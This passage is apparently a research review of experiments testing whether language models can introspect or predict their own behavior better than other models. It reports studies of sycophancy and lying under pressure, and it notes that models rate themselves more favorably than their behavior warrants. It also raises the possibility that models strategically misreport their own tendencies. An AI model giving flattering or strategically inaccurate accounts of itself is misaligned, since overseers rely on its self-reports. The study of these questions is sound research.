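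Comparing near-twins avoids this problem in principle, but the expected difference is tiny. If twin B is a noisy copy of A with a similarity of 0.95, and A's answers correlate at 0.18 with its own probabilities, A's advantage would be only 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009. A difference that small would be very hard to detect with eight models.

Other results from the grammar experiment are stronger evidence against self-access. On the disputed pairs, no correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, so any access must be poor. The regression estimates a correlation of about 0.13 between a model's answers and its own probabilities. If the answers were a noisy copy of those probabilities, their correlation with the probabilities of an unrelated model with a similarity of 0.5 should be about 0.07, but the regression estimates 0.13 there too. The answers seem to reflect something the models have in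 common, most likely the grammar of English, rather than each model's own probabilities. The word-prediction results don't separate these two possibilities as clearly.

This is perhaps unsurprising, because only three of the eight grammar prompts ask which sentence the model would produce. The rest ask which sentence is correct, acceptable or better, and a model can answer them from its knowledge of English without knowing anything about itself. When asked, the larger models chose the grammatical sentence more often than they assigned it the higher probability, which would be odd if their answers came from those probabilities.

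The word-prediction tests have a different problem. On Wikipedia and news text, almost every model picked the original word almost every time, so the results showed little that was particular to one model. On nonsense and random words, the prompted answers were close to random, so there was hardly any report to evaluate. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that another setting, such as one with larger closed models, might give a positive result.

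### Can a model tell its own sampling temperature?

In August 2025, the same three researchers and Harvey Lederman ran a simpler comparison to test whether models can report their own sampling temperature. It appeared in the paper that proposed the compute-based definition of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan had asked a Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They considered its correct answer a minimal example of introspection.

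Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

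They then took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and compared three kinds of judgment. The model that had just written the sentence judged its own temperature, the same model judged it in a new conversation that included the sentence and the original request, and a different model judged it from the same sentence and request. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

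This undercuts the elephant example, but it is weak evidence about self-prediction. The program that runs a model applies the temperature after the last layer has produced its output, so the setting is not in the model's hidden states when it picks a word. The model can only infer the temperature afterwards, from whether its text contains words it would have given a low probability. The study shows that the models failed to make this inference, even about their own text, but not that they would fail to report something their hidden states contain.

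### Fine-tuned models and their siblings

Neither study involved fine-tuning. The models that Binder and colleagues tested also did poorly before they were fine-tuned for self-prediction, so null results from models without this fine-tuning don't contradict theirs. The missing experiment would train a model and its close relatives on the same facts about that model.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025. They argue that models can learn to explain their own internal computations better than other models can. Their main target is Llama-3.1-8B, and the models that try to explain it include two close relatives. Llama-3-8B is the previous version, with the same architecture and very similar training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after additional training to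 follow instructions.

The main task is to describe features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that become active on certain kinds of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers took features that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, had found in the target, and their published descriptions. They inserted each feature's vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word, asked what it encodes, and trained the explainer to produce the published description. They then tested the explainer on 1,550 new features, and another language model scored how well its descriptions matched the published ones.

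A harder test used complete hidden states from the target, for which no published descriptions exist. Here the score reflects how well someone could predict, from the description alone, where in a text the vector would be active. All scores are scaled to 100:

| Explainer | Similarity of hidden states to target's | New features | Complete hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
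| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | not measured | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the nearest training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

On new features, the differences between the target and its two siblings are small and not statistically significant. On complete hidden states, the target matches Llama-3-8B and scores about three points higher than the instruction-tuned version. Qwen does much worse on both, and on complete hidden states it does worse than copying the nearest description.

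The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter Llama show how much of an outsider's disadvantage can come from unfamiliarity. Its hidden states have twice as many numbers as the target's, so it needs a conversion table to take in the target's vectors. The model scored 63.9 when this table started out random and it had to learn the table along with the task. It scored 74.1, only two points below the target, when the researchers first fitted the table to line up the target's hidden states with the larger model's own on the same text. This extra fitting gave the larger model no descriptions of features and only made the target's vectors look more like its own.

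The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57.1 on Gemma-2-9B's features, higher than Gemma-2-9B itself (43.5) and Llama-3.1-8B (34.5). Li and colleagues think the abilities gained from instruction tuning outweighed the slight mismatch between the two Gemma models' hidden states.

The paper concludes that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do, and reports that performance improves with the similarity of hidden states. In its results, this similarity largely accounts for the advantage of the fine-tuned versions. If privileged access means access that only the model itself has, the feature task does not show it, because a sibling model does just as well.

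The experiment is also an odd test of access, since every explainer receives the target's vector as input. The explainers differ in how well they can interpret the vector, and models with hidden states similar to the target's have an advantage. Even the "self" explainer is strictly a close variant of the target, because fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target.

The other two tasks show larger gaps. In activation patching, the researchers run the target on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its hidden states with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. These are the percentages of completely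 correct predictions:

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

As with self-prediction, each model is the best predictor only of itself. But Li and colleagues tested no siblings on these tasks, so the similarity objection remains unanswered. The patching advantage also doesn't depend much on reading hidden states. Without the patched vector, Qwen still predicted its own outcomes correctly 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama did with the vector. To predict what it would answer without the hint, a model can just work out its own answer, and a sibling that usually gives the same answers could do this nearly as well.

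### Are similarity and self-access really rivals?

Lindsey accepts both the self-prediction results and the similarity objection. He thinks models model themselves better than they model others because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts and distinctions it acquired in training. But he does not think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it is processing something. A model could use its abstractions to work out what it would say without representing that it is using them.

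This fits the feature results well. Llama-3-8B has nearly the same abstractions as Llama-3.1-8B, so it can interpret that model's features, while Qwen has to learn an unfamiliar set. But it also makes "privileged" access a matter of degree. A model with almost the same abstractions has almost the same access, so the privilege is shared within a model family rather than unique to one model.

Whether that matters depends on who counts as an outsider. Suppose an exact duplicate of a woman, in the same situation, could guess that the woman was hungry by noticing her own hunger. The woman would still have privileged access to her hunger, since the duplicate would be right only because the two match. If the woman then ate lunch and the duplicate did not, the woman's reports would change and the duplicate's guesses about her would be wrong. Similarly, a model may have access to itself even if a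 near-twin can predict it. The experiment can't distinguish access from resemblance without cases in which the two models differ.

### Testing where similar models disagree

Similarity between models can also hide self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, when they did not see the answer, Qwen and Llama models were about equally good at predicting whether either of them would answer a question correctly. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because if the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, each can predict the other by estimating its own chances.

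Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this explanation with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Rather than asking the models about themselves, they trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's as it read the question. Across all questions, classifiers that used another model's hidden states mostly did as well as those that used the target's own. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. On the remaining factual questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, the target's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5%, which held for every pair of models and every factual dataset. There was no such advantage in math.

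Selecting for disagreement puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign of its own success points to the target's failure. But the math results show that this selection doesn't guarantee a gap. The experiment therefore suggests that a model's hidden states contain some information about its own factual knowledge that other models' hidden states lack. It doesn't show whether the model can report that information.

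A decisive test of self-prediction would apply this method to two nearly identical models. An experimenter could start with two copies of a model, A and B, and fine-tune B on a little unrelated material so that it answers some prompts differently from A. The experimenter would then train both copies to predict A's answers from the same records, including records of prompts on which the copies differ, and test them on new prompts on which they differ. Repeating the experiment with B as the target would rule out the possibility that one copy is simply better at prediction.

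B's own answer is wrong on every one of these prompts, so B would need enough training to stop giving that answer as its prediction. If B then caught up with A, A's initial advantage would have come from the match between its own answers and the ones it had to predict, and another model could make up for that by learning enough about A. If A stayed ahead however much B learned about it, overall similarity could not explain the gap, because the two models would be nearly identical and would have the same records.

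Binder and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they changed GPT-4o's behavior and found that its predictions matched its new answers more often than its old ones. The old version is about as similar to the new one as another model could be, and the comparison used only prompts on which the two gave different answers. But the researchers did not train the old version to predict the new one, so they don't know how well a very similar model with the same information would have done.

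## How can a model predict an answer it has not given?

Binder and colleagues proposed that models predict themselves by self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer internally and then identifies a property of it. Their experiments tested whether models can predict themselves but did not test this mechanism.

Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. The early layers process the quoted words much as they would if those words were the whole prompt, and by the middle layers the hidden states contain "Fuji" as the likely next word. The later layers combine this with the request for a second character to produce "u". The model must have learned how "Fuji" is spelled to do this, because it processes the word as one or two tokens rather than four letters.

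A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if the model computes "Fuji" near the last layer, too few layers remain to spell it. This isn't a problem when the model answers the bare prompt, because it then needs "Fuji" only by the last layer. A model could therefore be good at answering and still be bad at predicting its answers.

Research on other two-step questions suggests that this is an obstacle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but their higher layers often failed to use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), newly trained models gave people's birth years almost perfectly when one step was enough. When they had to go through an intermediate person, most did little better than random guessing. Only models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about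 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that gain. These models are much smaller than Llama 70B, but the result makes it less surprising that GPT-3.5 could repeat its answers but not extract a letter from them.

### What self-simulation predicts

Each pass through the layers produces one token, so self-simulation should work for the start of an answer and break down soon afterwards. This fits the steep fall in accuracy after the first word and the failures on stories and reviews. It also fits *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which found no advantage for self-trained models on more realistic behavior. A rival explanation is that the model uses a stored description of its own tendencies. Such a description should help most with general questions, like whether a review would be negative, and very little with second letters, so the failure on movie reviews is some evidence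 against this explanation.

Good calibration is evidence that a model represents several possible answers when it predicts its own. Take again the model that might name a cat, a bear or a bat. The program picks at random only after the last layer, so the model can't get the right spread of letters by settling on one animal at random and then spelling it. Its middle layers have to carry several candidates forward in roughly the right proportions. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* likewise suggests that the model may simulate a distribution of answers and not just the most likely one. The good calibration on words and letters supports this, though Llama's poor calibration on dilemmas does not.

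If further fine-tuning, with no training on predictions, changes the model's answer from "Fuji" to "Everest", the later layers receive a different word and the predicted second letter should change from "u" to "v". On average, predictions matched the new behavior more often than the old. But Llama mostly predicted its old behavior on questions about two named options, which self-simulation doesn't explain.

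These are all indirect tests. A direct test would be to look for "Fuji" in the middle layers of an open model such as Llama, replace it with "Everest", and check whether the output changes from "u" to "v". Binder and colleagues left the study of mechanisms in open models to future work.

In a related test, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, for example between two washing machines. Each character had randomly generated preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83,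 although the model was never trained on such reports.

The researchers then removed the fine-tuning from one layer after another. The results suggested that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier between those two points. In a smaller, 40-layer model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports than training all of them. We would expect this if a report can use only information present before the layers that put it into words.

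They also found that accurate reporters used more of the same fine-tuned parameters for choosing and for reporting. On a measure of this overlap where 1 means an identical pattern, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08, though some inaccurate reporters scored higher than some accurate ones. The study supports the idea that reports need information early and can share machinery with behavior. It doesn't show self-simulation, because a model can't read a list of five weights off a single simulated choice.

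### Simulation or rewording?

One of the commenters who thought the hypothetical question merely rewords the original offered an analogy. If we split a dataset in half and fit a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well agree with each other more than with either logistic model, but nobody would call linear regression introspective.

The researchers replied that models that haven't been fine-tuned do poorly on the hypothetical questions, which would be odd if these were just the original ones reworded. Before fine-tuning, Llama 70B even predicted GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 predicted itself. But two points weaken this reply. Many of the failures were refusals, and the commenters hold that models learn the rewording during fine-tuning.

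Rewording and self-simulation are hard to tell apart because both have the model work out "Fuji" and take its second letter. They would lead to different predictions if the model's response included more than the answer or didn't give one. Suppose a model asked to name a country would refuse, or would start with "Sure". If it only reworded the question, it would predict the second letter of a country's name, whereas if it simulated its response, it would predict the second letter of the refusal or of "Sure". The short answers in the original experiment make such cases unlikely.

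One of the researchers argued that even the simple strategy can teach a model something about itself. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several others. A person who imagines standing at the lever may discover that she would pull it, and so learn something about her values. Whether a model learns anything comparable depends on the question. Its answer on whether a company should introduce subscription fees might reveal something particular to it, but its answer about the capital of France does not. This seems right, though the person in the trolley case also draws a conclusion about herself.

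### A benchmark for untrained models

*Me, Myself, and π* defines introspection so that self-simulation counts. A model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it outputs token a after text s. The model is "f-introspective" for some function f if it can directly and accurately compute f(π(a|s), s). If f picks out the second word of the output, for instance, the model must give that word without writing the response first. The definition doesn't require privileged access, so a model that guesses "The" because many answers start that way would qualify if it were right often enough.

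The paper therefore compares how well models predict themselves and each other, with no fine-tuning for the task. On average they predicted themselves better (p = 0.021). Its results table has an unexplained row called "Self Introspection", which seems to give the average score of models on themselves, while the other rows give each model's average across the models it was predicting. If so, the size of the advantage varies a lot by task:

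| Task | Average of ten models | Models on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of one's response | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after written reasoning | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Pick the prompt that produced a given response | 43.4% | 39.1% |
| Guess a secret word from clues | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The advantage is largest on dilemmas and small on word prediction, the task closest to the Fuji example. The other models had no training data about the model they were predicting, and the comparison doesn't control for similarity between the models. The result is therefore weaker evidence of privileged access than the experiment by Binder and colleagues, but it suggests that a model can have some advantage in predicting itself without being trained to do so.

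The dilemma task poses a problem for self-simulation, because a model can't do a page of reasoning in a single pass. The experimenters had each model reason in writing ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave for the two options. They then had it respond without written reasoning, either by giving probabilities directly (its gut answer) or by predicting what it would conclude after reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer than the gut answer to the average from the written reasoning.

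But a model could achieve this just by being less confident. The experimenters measured closeness by KL divergence, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that often happens. If the reasoned answer is 60–40 and the gut answer is 95–5, the divergence is 0.56. A forecast of 50–50 lowers it to 0.02 without any knowledge of how the reasoning would go.

To explain the difference, the experimenters examined Qwen3-32B. Language models use attention to determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In layer 60, where the gut answer and the prediction diverged, the last token spread its attention more widely when the model was predicting. Copying this attention pattern into the run that gave the gut answer reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. The paper calls the effect "attention diffusion" and conjectures that it leads to a broader analysis of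 the dilemma, as written reasoning would. But most of the shift remains unexplained, and the prediction prompt's extra instructions could themselves spread attention. The analysis also covers only dilemmas, so it doesn't explain how a model gets from "Fuji" to "u".

The paper's experiment with Qwen3-8B is more relevant. Training the model to produce arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answer also improved its predictions of those words. But the experiment restricted the model to the 50 possible labels, and the right answer was the trained label itself, so a model could pass by ignoring the question and producing the label it associated with the prompt. The experiment therefore supports the first half of self-simulation, in which the quoted prompt calls up the usual answer, but it did not test the second half, in which the model extracts a property of that answer.

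### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues would not count self-simulation as introspection in the strong sense, because it requires no second-order computation. They compare this kind of computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every language model uses its hidden states, but this does not show that it represents them as its own.

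Accurate reports aren't enough to show that a model represents its own hidden states. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large. The rule could reliably detect tampering without representing anything about hidden states as such, just as a metal strip can bend in the heat without representing the temperature. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also uses for other purposes (such as hedging its answers), and that can be distinguished from its usual triggers.

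Experiments by Singh and colleagues show that a test can fail to establish even privileged access. In a test by Ji-An and colleagues, experimenters label sentences according to a model's hidden states, show the model some examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before any layer has processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model, so success at the task doesn't require access to later hidden states. When the researchers made the labels independent of the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This criticism doesn't apply to self-prediction, where Singh and colleagues dispute only the second-order computation.

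*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence for second-order computation in another task, in which a model reports whether and where experimenters have altered its hidden states. The study identifies internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names. It argues that, before generating an answer, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it. This is more complex than a simple threshold, but the paper calls the evidence indirect. A mechanism that detects a change and then controls whether the model reports it could work without representing hidden states as hidden states.

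The demand may also be less clear than it sounds. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that there may be no sharp theoretical line between responding to a stimulus and responding to one's representation of it, especially if one representation can serve both purposes. If the same hidden state represents both "Fuji" and "what I would answer", it is not obvious what further fact would determine whether the model has represented its own answer.

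### Do people do it differently?

People often find out what they think about a subject by considering the subject itself rather than examining their minds. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same facts as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because one looks through the belief to the world.

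*Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011) debates how this can produce knowledge. On Byrne's account, a person infers "I believe that p" from p. This is a bad argument, since the fact that a war is coming implies nothing about anyone's beliefs. But a person must believe the premise to draw the inference, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. The method requires only the abilities a person already uses to think about the world, not an inner sense. It also works only for one's own beliefs, because inferring that André believes p from p will often give the wrong result.

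Similarly, in self-simulation the model works out which country comes next, and the result is informative about the model because the model itself produced it. The cross-trained models even seem to make the mistake about André. After GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama, its predictions matched its own behavior more often than Llama's. If Byrne is right about people, a model's reliance on ordinary processing is no reason to deny it self-knowledge.

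Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, objects that the method can create a belief instead of revealing one. Someone asked whether she believes that it is raining may look out of the window and form the belief on the spot, just as she could answer a question about whether her toes are wiggling by wiggling them. But Gertler accepts that considering a question can reveal a standing disposition, such as the tendency to agree that there are no bicycles on the moon, as long as the person uses only information she already has. (She doubts that this restricted method still counts as looking outward.)

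Her objection is weaker against self-prediction, because self-prediction asks about a disposition. A model answering in a single pass also can't gather new evidence, since it has only its weights and the prompt. However, the hypothetical wording could itself change the answer the model works out.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge transparency accounts of introspection but set them aside because they are easier to satisfy. They target the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. Binder and colleagues' definition does not require such a capacity, so the two groups can agree about what the self-trained Llama does and disagree only about whether to call it introspection.

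The model's process may still differ from a person's. Byrne's inference ends in "I believe that p", which uses the concept of belief and the first person. The corresponding thought for the model would be "I would answer 'Fuji'". But a model can go straight from "Fuji" to its second letter, "u", without that thought and get the same score.

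## Does the advantage appear in newer and more realistic tests?

Predicting the second letter of a country's name is easy to test but has little practical use. A developer would rather know why a model made a mistake, or how often it would give in when a user pushes back. In 2026, several groups tested whether models can answer such questions about themselves better than an outsider can. Some found no clear advantage and others found a small one.

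### Would a different prompt have changed the answer?

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of randomNum(10, 2) in 26 of 30 responses when explaining a piece of code that generates random numbers. For instance, it claimed that the function returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused the error.

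*Would this change your answer?* collected thousands of cases like this one, mostly from real user conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behavior, edited the prompt in ways that might explain it, and measured how often the behavior still occurred. Each edit is paired with a claim that it would change the behavior. The claim counts as true if the edit shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it shifted it by at most 15. The paper excludes edits that fell in between. Renaming Gemma's parameters shifted the frequency by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are hard to spot because the agent only tried edits that seemed promising.

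In the test, a model sees its own response, reads a claim about it and answers yes or no. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about itself and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Both got much better at judging new claims and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had read the same conversations.

The training also made the models better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, which they had not been trained to do. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change nearly every time. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral conflict, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the hint changed its answer and 9% of those where it didn't. For hints on multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still predicted a change far too often.

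None of this requires privileged access, since a model could learn which kinds of edits tend to matter. The researchers therefore trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. They then tested the trained models on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama. Neither model beat the other on claims about itself.

This is a good test because the outsider had exactly the same data. But it involved only one pair of small models, and it's unclear how much there was for a model to find in itself. In a related experiment from the same study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a model's hidden states into words or lists of concepts, and asked it to judge claims about Gemma. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 is guessing).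 Opus scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool describes hidden states in full sentences, and its output gave the edited feature as the cause of the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims.

Perhaps hidden states don't contain the causal link in a form that people or the model could read. The researchers point out that the tools may also be bad at finding it.

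*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result. In its experiments, Llama explained Qwen's behavior and Qwen explained Llama's. The model that had produced the behavior had no consistent advantage in explaining it, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behavior was its own.

### Questions about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know their own tendencies. They used nine public evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure, and nine models from six companies. They ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it drops a correct answer in that subject when the user disagrees. The model predicts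 its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

These are the average scores across models and evaluations:

| Predictor | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
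| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

More information helps predict a model's behavior, but asking the model about itself does not. Measuring how often other models cave in on chemistry questions would give a better estimate of how often Llama would cave in than asking Llama.

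Two of these comparisons are not entirely fair. An average of several models' answers contains less noise than one model's answer, which could explain some of the gap between 0.35 and 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be better than the smaller models at reading a table of past rates. But Blandfort and Pawar ran a cleaner version of each comparison. In the first, they compared every model's answers with its own behavior and with the behavior of the others. The average correlation was 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the others'. In the second, six models read their own records and one another's. The correlation was 0.24 when a model predicted itself from its own record and 0.25 when it predicted another model from that model's record.

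A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of behavior that was specific to each model. They calculated this share as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The shares ranged from 0.04 on a test of exam performance to about 0.97 on tests of whether an agent follows company policy.

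The policy tests are also among the hardest to predict, because they involve long interactions and the model sees only the opening. Its failure there may reflect the difficulty of forecasting more than a lack of self-knowledge. The strongest evidence for the null result therefore comes from the bias evaluation, where models differ a lot and each item needs only one response. In that evaluation, questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general both gave a correlation of 0.26.

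However, when a model had the exact questions, its answers about itself still added a little information about its behavior after accounting for how other models behave (a partial correlation of 0.12). Most of this came from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as proof of self-knowledge, because it could also come from a better general understanding of the questions.

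Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general did consistently make the models' predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

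The two questions originally differed in more than their subject, so Blandfort and Pawar wrote versions that differed only in whom they asked about. When the description addressed the model as "you", the question about AI in general still produced better predictions (0.19 against 0.11). When they also removed "you" from the description, the two questions did about equally well (0.06 against 0.07). They think "would you" leads the model to state a policy. A model asked whether it would cave in tends to answer "I would not" and predict a rate of exactly zero, but the same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI assistants.

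The researchers then checked whether the difference between a model's prediction for itself and its prediction for AI in general matched the difference between its behavior and the average model's. A model that knows it is unusually sycophantic, for example, should predict a higher rate of sycophancy for itself than for AI in general. They found no such relationship with any of the wordings.

Models might know their tendencies and not admit them, so Blandfort and Pawar tried slang, anonymity and question formats that made an admission deniable. A few of these worked for a single model, but none worked across models. The researchers concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. On four evaluations that suited both frontier and smaller models, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, a difference that could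 easily be chance.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. It asked 14 models about 23 everyday habits, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. Their answers matched their most common behavior on 50.9% of the habits, against 33.3% for random guessing. The study did not test whether other models could predict these habits, so another model might have guessed just as well.

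### Training changes the behavior to be predicted

The models in these comparisons had no training in predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior.

They chose a bias toward answering "yes", which differs a lot between models. Some test questions are worded so that "yes" endorses a certain behavior and others so that "no" does. A model's bias is how much more often it endorses the behavior when the endorsing answer is "yes". After training on some categories of questions, all four models predicted this bias better on 40 new categories. The correlation for Gemma-4-31B, for instance, rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

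But the fine-tuning also changed the bias itself, by an average of about 5 percentage points for Gemma and 27 for Llama-3.3-70B. The training examples therefore describe how the model behaved before fine-tuning. If researchers score the new model against that old behavior, they may mistake a description of the old model for self-knowledge. Training the model again on its new behavior could change that behavior again.

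Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes how it behaved before training. Their results table, read as labeled, seems to show a more favorable result, with Llama's predictions correlating at 0.93 with its own bias and at 0.74 with the training target. If that reading is right, Llama's predictions had largely changed along with its behavior, much as GPT-4o's did in the experiment by Binder and colleagues.

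Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41 after training. But Gemma had also become more like other models, so predictions based on those models' average behavior also improved, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. For Llama, the remaining gain was only 0.09.

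*Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B to judge claims about itself, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary prompts. The penalty kept the model's behavior almost constant but didn't improve its predictions. Changes in behavior during training are therefore unlikely to explain why the paper found no advantage for self-trained models.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 questions about properties of a model's next response. They then tested whether it had improved the models' knowledge of their general tendencies:

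| Model | Predicting a property of one response, before → after | Always guessing the most common answer | Correlation of self-reports with general tendencies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

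The first column confirms that models can learn to predict single responses. It also suggests that some newer models can do this without training, since Gemma and DeepSeek started well above the baseline. But it doesn't confirm that models predict themselves better than other models can predict them, because the comparison includes no cross-trained model.

The numbers in the last column hardly change. Learning to predict its answer to one prompt doesn't teach a model how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they describe as an interpretation rather than a finding. When a model reads a prompt, its hidden states already contain information about its likely answer, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to use that information. The model's weights also determine how often it gives in across a thousand conversations, but no single pass through its layers computes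 that rate. Fine-tuning can then only teach the model to associate certain kinds of questions with certain rates, and those associations wouldn't carry over to new kinds of questions. Training a classifier to predict a model's rates from its hidden states could test this, but they left that for later work.

### Explanations that help an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable of the new results, from a different kind of test. It measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. Suppose a model reads a patient's details, predicts heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, then guesses what the first model would say about a similar patient who differs in, say, age and cholesterol. If the explanation emphasizes age and the second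 patient is much younger, the observer can guess that the answer will change.

The observer guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, observers were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. This improvement of 10.3 points was about 36% of the 28.8 points possible. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

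An explanation might help simply because it adds context, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
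| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
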